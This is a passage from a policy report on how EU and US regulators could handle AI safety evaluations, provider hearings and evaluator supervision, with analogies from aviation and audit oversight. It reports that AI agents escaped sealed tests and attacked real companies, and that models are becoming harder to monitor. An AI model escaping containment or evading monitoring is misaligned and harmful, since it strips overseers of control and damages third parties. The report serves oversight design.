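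Two New York bills would together combine the approaches. Senator Gounardes's verification bill keeps each developer's framework as the main standard. A companion bill would have the state office set minimum standards for all frameworks to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", according to Legilist's *S 10456* (2026). Corvane would then have to meet the minimum, and Halden could still promise more in its framework.

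Halden would still take some risk by promising more than the minimum. The law could reduce that risk by penalising only breaches of the minimum and misleading statements. Other missed promises would be disclosed in the published report but not penalised. The auditor should give separate conclusions on whether the company met the minimum and whether it kept its own promises. Each minimum criterion could expire after two years unless the office renewed it, which would force officials to review outdated rules.

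The Illinois Act contains no power of this kind, but the state's emergency management agency could recommend adding one. By 1 January 2029, and every year after that, the agency must report to the legislature with any changes it recommends to the law. The first report is due a year after the audit duty begins, when at least some of the published audits should show how much the companies had promised.

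## Supervising evaluators, hearing providers and acting on results

Suppose Ines Marek finishes the Commission's biology test of H5 in March 2028 and reports that the helpful-only version gave dangerous help with a virus in 9 of 3,000 runs. Her report has no legal force by itself. The Commission must decide whether Halden has broken the AI Act, and Halden has a right to reply before the Commission can fine it. Articles 5 to 14 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 govern most of the steps between the report and any fine.

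### From the report to a decision

The Commission's mildest response is to request safety measures under Article 93 of the Act. If Halden offers to take them, the Commission can make the offer binding. It can also ask Halden to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For a breach of the Act, it can open proceedings that may end in a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

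Article 5 of the European Commission's regulation allows *interim measures* before proceedings begin. The Commission can keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and if it has made a *prima facie* finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach but Halden hasn't yet had the chance to rebut it.

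This is the strongest power in the regulation and the most loosely drafted. Article 5 sets no maximum duration for an order and doesn't require the Commission to hear the provider first, though general EU law may. It provides for orders "before opening proceedings", so it is unclear whether the Commission could make one if the danger emerged three months into a case. A dangerous test result is not in itself an infringement. If Halden had followed every measure in the code and Marek still found a flaw, the Commission would have to argue that Halden's risk assessment was inadequate, or rely on Article 93 instead.

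A provider challenging an order would probably attack its legal basis. The Act lets the Commission use an implementing act for the "detailed arrangements" of evaluations and for procedural safeguards. Halden could argue that keeping a product off the market is too serious to count as either and belongs in the Act itself, as the Court of Justice held in 2012 about border guards' powers. The Commission could reply that the Act already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only deals with timing. The outcome is hard to predict. An order that expired after 60 days unless the Commission renewed it would be easier to defend.

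### Halden's right to reply

The Commission must send Halden its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer before it can impose a fine. If it sends them on 3 April 2028, the earliest possible deadline is 24 April. The answer may be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence. The regulation doesn't provide for an oral hearing, although companies can request one in EU competition cases.

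Three weeks is enough time to prepare a legal argument but not to repeat an experiment. Marek had 20 business days, about four weeks, for her test, and Halden would need at least as long to repeat it. Halden may not even know what she asked H5, because the Commission can require a provider to turn off logging. Halden can ask for more time, and the Commission should grant it whenever the dispute depends on repeating a test.

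Halden can see the Commission's file only after the preliminary findings arrive. It then gets the documents cited in those findings, with other people's secrets removed. The unredacted file normally goes only to a small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not share it with Halden. This is reasonable because the file might contain the secrets of Halden's rival Corvane, or Marek's questions about viruses. But it means Halden's engineers, who know H5 best, can't examine all the evidence against it. The outside advisers have one week to request versions that Halden's staff may read, and the Commission will agree only in exceptional cases.

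The right of access does not cover internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel. If an earlier evaluator had tested H5 and found nothing, the Commission might treat the evaluator's report as internal, even though Halden would badly need it for its defence. The Commission should therefore put every evaluator's final report on the file.

Anyone who has supplied documents may have to mark the secrets in them and justify each claim. If they don't, the Commission may treat the documents as not confidential. If the Commission wants to disclose something over the owner's objection, it must give reasons and wait at least another week, which gives the owner time to go to court.

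Under Article 14, the Commission is deemed not to have received a file that contains malware. This rule fits AI testing badly, because malicious code that the model wrote may be the main evidence from a hacking test. The sender gets a chance to correct the problem, but the access decision should specify a safe way to deliver such code from the start.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case with a formal decision. It can reopen the case if Halden breaks a binding commitment, if the decision relied on misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. They may also comment before the Commission closes a case that began with their complaint.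 A hospital that H5 had attacked would have no such right unless it also built products on H5.

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step, even a request for documents, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. For a breach that ended on 1 May 2027, the final date would be 1 May 2037, unless a court case paused the period. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that draft rules affecting Google's and Meta's AI would use the same ten-year cap. A company may delete a model after two years, well before the deadline for a fine. The regulation doesn't require Halden to keep a copy of H5, so the Commission should require it to do so in its access decision.

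### When the provider and the evaluator disagree

Halden might reply that only two of Marek's nine dangerous answers should count, because the other seven contained mistakes that would have ruined the virus work. That would lower the upper limit on the true failure rate, at 95% confidence, from 0.52% to 0.21%. The argument matters for the size of the risk, but it doesn't show that the rate is below 0.1%.

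The regulation contains no procedure for settling a scientific dispute. The Commission decides, and the Court of Justice can review any fine. Before deciding, the Commission could ask two biologists to mark the nine answers without knowing who had called them dangerous. It should mix in some answers that both sides accept as harmless, so the markers don't assume every answer is suspect. That would take a few days and cost far less than a new test.

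Some disputes are about policy. Halden might accept all nine answers but object that no criminal could obtain the helpful-only version. Another test can't settle whether the law should count that risk, so the Commission itself should answer the objection and give reasons. In either case, Marek should record her findings in writing before she reads Halden's reply, and explain any later change. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether she had corrected an error or given in to pressure.

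Marek owes the Commission confidentiality, so she can't publish her results on her own initiative. Halden may publish its own account, but it may use documents from the Commission's file only in the proceedings and related cases. The Commission may disclose what it needs to prove an infringement, but the regulation doesn't require it to publish an evaluator's report. Halden could therefore announce that a government test had gone well, and only an official could contradict it in detail.

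The Commission should publish a short summary of each evaluation, giving the model version, the question, the access level, the conclusion and Halden's response. The summary could leave out the dangerous prompts and answers. If the model is still on sale with an unrepaired flaw, the Commission could delay publication until the flaw is repaired. The EU code allows a similar delay for evaluators who test released models.

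### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Two days earlier, officials confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their hacking incidents before making the incidents public, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*.

The first formal requests for information followed within a month. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which looks like a mistake, since Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

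More than 30 companies had to explain why they had not published summaries of their training data and how they complied with copyright law. Separately, developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control the same day.

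OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some from the press.

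At the same meeting with journalists, Virkkunen described using outside experts to test very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her reading goes further than the Act's text. If the Commission adopts it, a company such as Meta will find it much harder to avoid outside evaluators by declining to sign the code.

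The two companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, people familiar with the matter said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the information requests, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission had not fined anyone under these rules, and does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92.

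One of the two legal obstacles to any case over the summer's incidents is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, although not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be sealed. The companies can argue that they intended a simulation. The Commission can answer that Article 55 requires them to assess risks from a model's development, and that an attack on a real company counts as testing in real-world conditions. The exemption would not protect a company that was testing a model it already sold in Europe.

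Timing is another difficulty, because most of the known break-ins happened before 2 August. The companies' safety duties already applied, but the Commission couldn't yet impose fines, and a company could argue that a fine would punish it retroactively. The Commission would have a stronger case over failures that continued after that date, such as an uncorrected, inadequate risk assessment or a misleading answer to its questions.

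Staffing may be a bigger problem than either. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit responsible at 36 people. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The campaign group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself. This would make the Commission less dependent on the companies' own accounts, but it would need still more specialists.

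### Supervising the evaluators

Marek can also make mistakes. The regulation doesn't list careless testing as a ground for dismissing an expert, and it doesn't provide for inspections, repeat tests or temporary suspension. The Commission could add these to the contract it signs with each evaluator, using a scale such as the following.

| What the supervisor finds | Action against the evaluator | Treatment of the results |
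|---|---|---|
| Late or incomplete logs | Warning, with a date for correction | They stand |
| A repeat test gives a very different score, with no sign of dishonesty | No new tests of that kind until the teams have explained the gap | The Commission waits for the explanation |
| An undeclared payment or a possible leak | Immediate suspension, with a decision within 30 days | Another evaluator repeats the important tests |
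| Invented results | Removal from the standing list, with published reasons | The Commission withdraws them and checks earlier reports |

Without the 30-day limit, a four-person firm could go bankrupt during a long suspension, even if the suspicion proved false. A provider should be able to report concerns, but its complaint alone shouldn't trigger a suspension. Otherwise, Halden could stop any test it disliked.

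### Boeing and the limits of delegation

The American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft. It has long authorised some manufacturers' employees to do part of the work on its behalf. Boeing chose and managed its employees who did this work.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could operate at lower speeds and move the tail about four times as far, but important FAA officials did not know about the change. Over the same period, the FAA increased the share of certification plans it had delegated to Boeing from about a third to nearly nine-tenths. False sensor readings then triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346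 people.

The delegated employees were experts, but they worked for a company in a hurry. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a congressional committee later obtained, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would respond to a fault in about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator.

Congress tightened the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and manufacturers face penalties for interfering with them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including changes to systems such as MCAS. The FAA may not delegate decisions on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's structure still made it possible to retaliate against employees who act for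 the FAA.

AI regulators can use the rule about assumptions almost unchanged. A developer's staff may run most of the tests, but the regulator should itself examine the assumptions behind them, such as that a test network has no route to the internet. The duty to disclose changes is also worth copying, but with a higher threshold, because Halden might update H5 every month, whereas a certified aircraft design changes slowly. Halden should have to notify the AI Office when an update removes a safeguard or raises the score on a test for a dangerous ability.

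The EU code relies on company staff even more than the FAA did, because Halden's testers owe no duty to the AI Office. Protecting employees who speak up is therefore especially important. The AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler, but it won't help if employees fear that using it will end their careers.

### Inspecting audit firms

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. It visits the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some audits, read the auditors' working papers and check whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

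The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest American firms, the 2024 rate was 20%. Inspectors choose riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A deficiency means that the auditor hadn't done enough to know whether the company's accounts were right, not that the accounts were wrong.

These firms have long experience, follow detailed standards and are inspected regularly, so the first AI auditors are unlikely to do better. The inspections work only because auditors must keep full records. The Illinois law's limits on note-taking could leave an inspector with almost no records to review.

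The PCAOB's approach to quality control is also worth copying. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's internal systems private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't dealt with them. This approach would give evaluators a reason to fix weaknesses quickly, without revealing them to hackers. But a supervisor should disclose any failure that makes a published safety result unreliable.

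Inspectors also need to keep their plans secret. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty after some of its senior staff used stolen PCAOB information about which audits the inspectors would choose, and altered past work. In AI, the supervisor might oversee only half a dozen evaluations a year. A sample of these would tell it little and be easy to guess, so it should inspect every evaluation until the field is larger.

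It could also repeat the work under the same conditions, which a PCAOB inspector can rarely do. With a saved copy of H5, the same tools and Marek's prompts, a second team could check whether it got similar results. This is another reason to make providers preserve the tested version.

### Britain's skilled person reports

Britain's financial regulators can order an independent report on a bank or other firm under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The report is written by a *skilled person*, often an accountant, lawyer or consultant. The regulator sets the questions. It can appoint the reviewer directly or approve one the firm proposes, and the firm pays in either case. The firm's staff and suppliers must help the reviewer.

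This would suit AI because a small regulator could investigate a difficult question without employing its own team for every subject. If the AI Office doubted Halden's account of how it guards H5, it could order a report on that alone. The arrangement also costs the public less than an evaluation the Commission pays for, and gives the regulator more control than an audit where the developer chooses the auditor.

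The reviewer may still hope for later work from the firm, and the firm usually sees a draft to correct factual errors. An AI regulator should always appoint the reviewer itself and receive the draft when the company does, so that it can see any later changes.

Secrecy has also caused disputes. In 2014 the regulator ordered a review of how the bank RBS had treated struggling small businesses. It received the final report in 2016 but published only summaries, partly because the law restricted what it could disclose. A parliamentary committee published the full text in February 2018. An AI law could avoid a similar dispute by setting a publication deadline and listing the only grounds for leaving something out.

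### Review dates, expiry and triggers

The Commission adopted Regulation 2026/1755 on 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. None of the regulation's articles deals with containing a test. The regulation has no review date or expiry clause, so officials have no set time to add what they have learned since.

A review date requires officials to reconsider a rule but leaves it in force. For rules on evaluating powerful models, the first review could come after a year and later ones every two years. The reviewer should publish how many evaluations took place, how long each took, how often repeat tests gave different results and which access requests providers resisted. Without this information, a review would mostly collect opinions people already held.

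An expiry clause is stronger, since the rule lapses unless someone renews it. It suits technical detail, such as a list of approved tests or the score that counts as dangerous, but it is risky for legal protections. An American law shielded companies from lawsuits when they shared information about cyber threats. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, while Congress was deadlocked over the budget, and Congress took about six weeks to restore it. If Britain's testing defence lapsed, a charity could be left holding illegal images without a defence. A protection that expires should still cover tests already under way and allow time to delete the material.

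Dates alone are too slow for AI. An instrument should also list events that force an early review, such as:

- a model reaching a real system that its test was meant to exclude
- most new models scoring above 95% on a required test, which would then no longer distinguish between them
- two searches in a year failing to find a qualified evaluator
- a repeat test contradicting a result on which an official had relied.

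Within 30 days of such an event, the responsible official should have to publish either a proposed change to the rule or the reasons for keeping it as it is. An urgent change could take effect immediately and lapse after six months unless confirmed through the usual procedure. Someone other than that official should be able to declare that the event has happened, because officials may be slow to notice evidence that their own rule has failed. In the EU, the scientific panel could do this, as long as members who worked on the relevant evaluation took no part.
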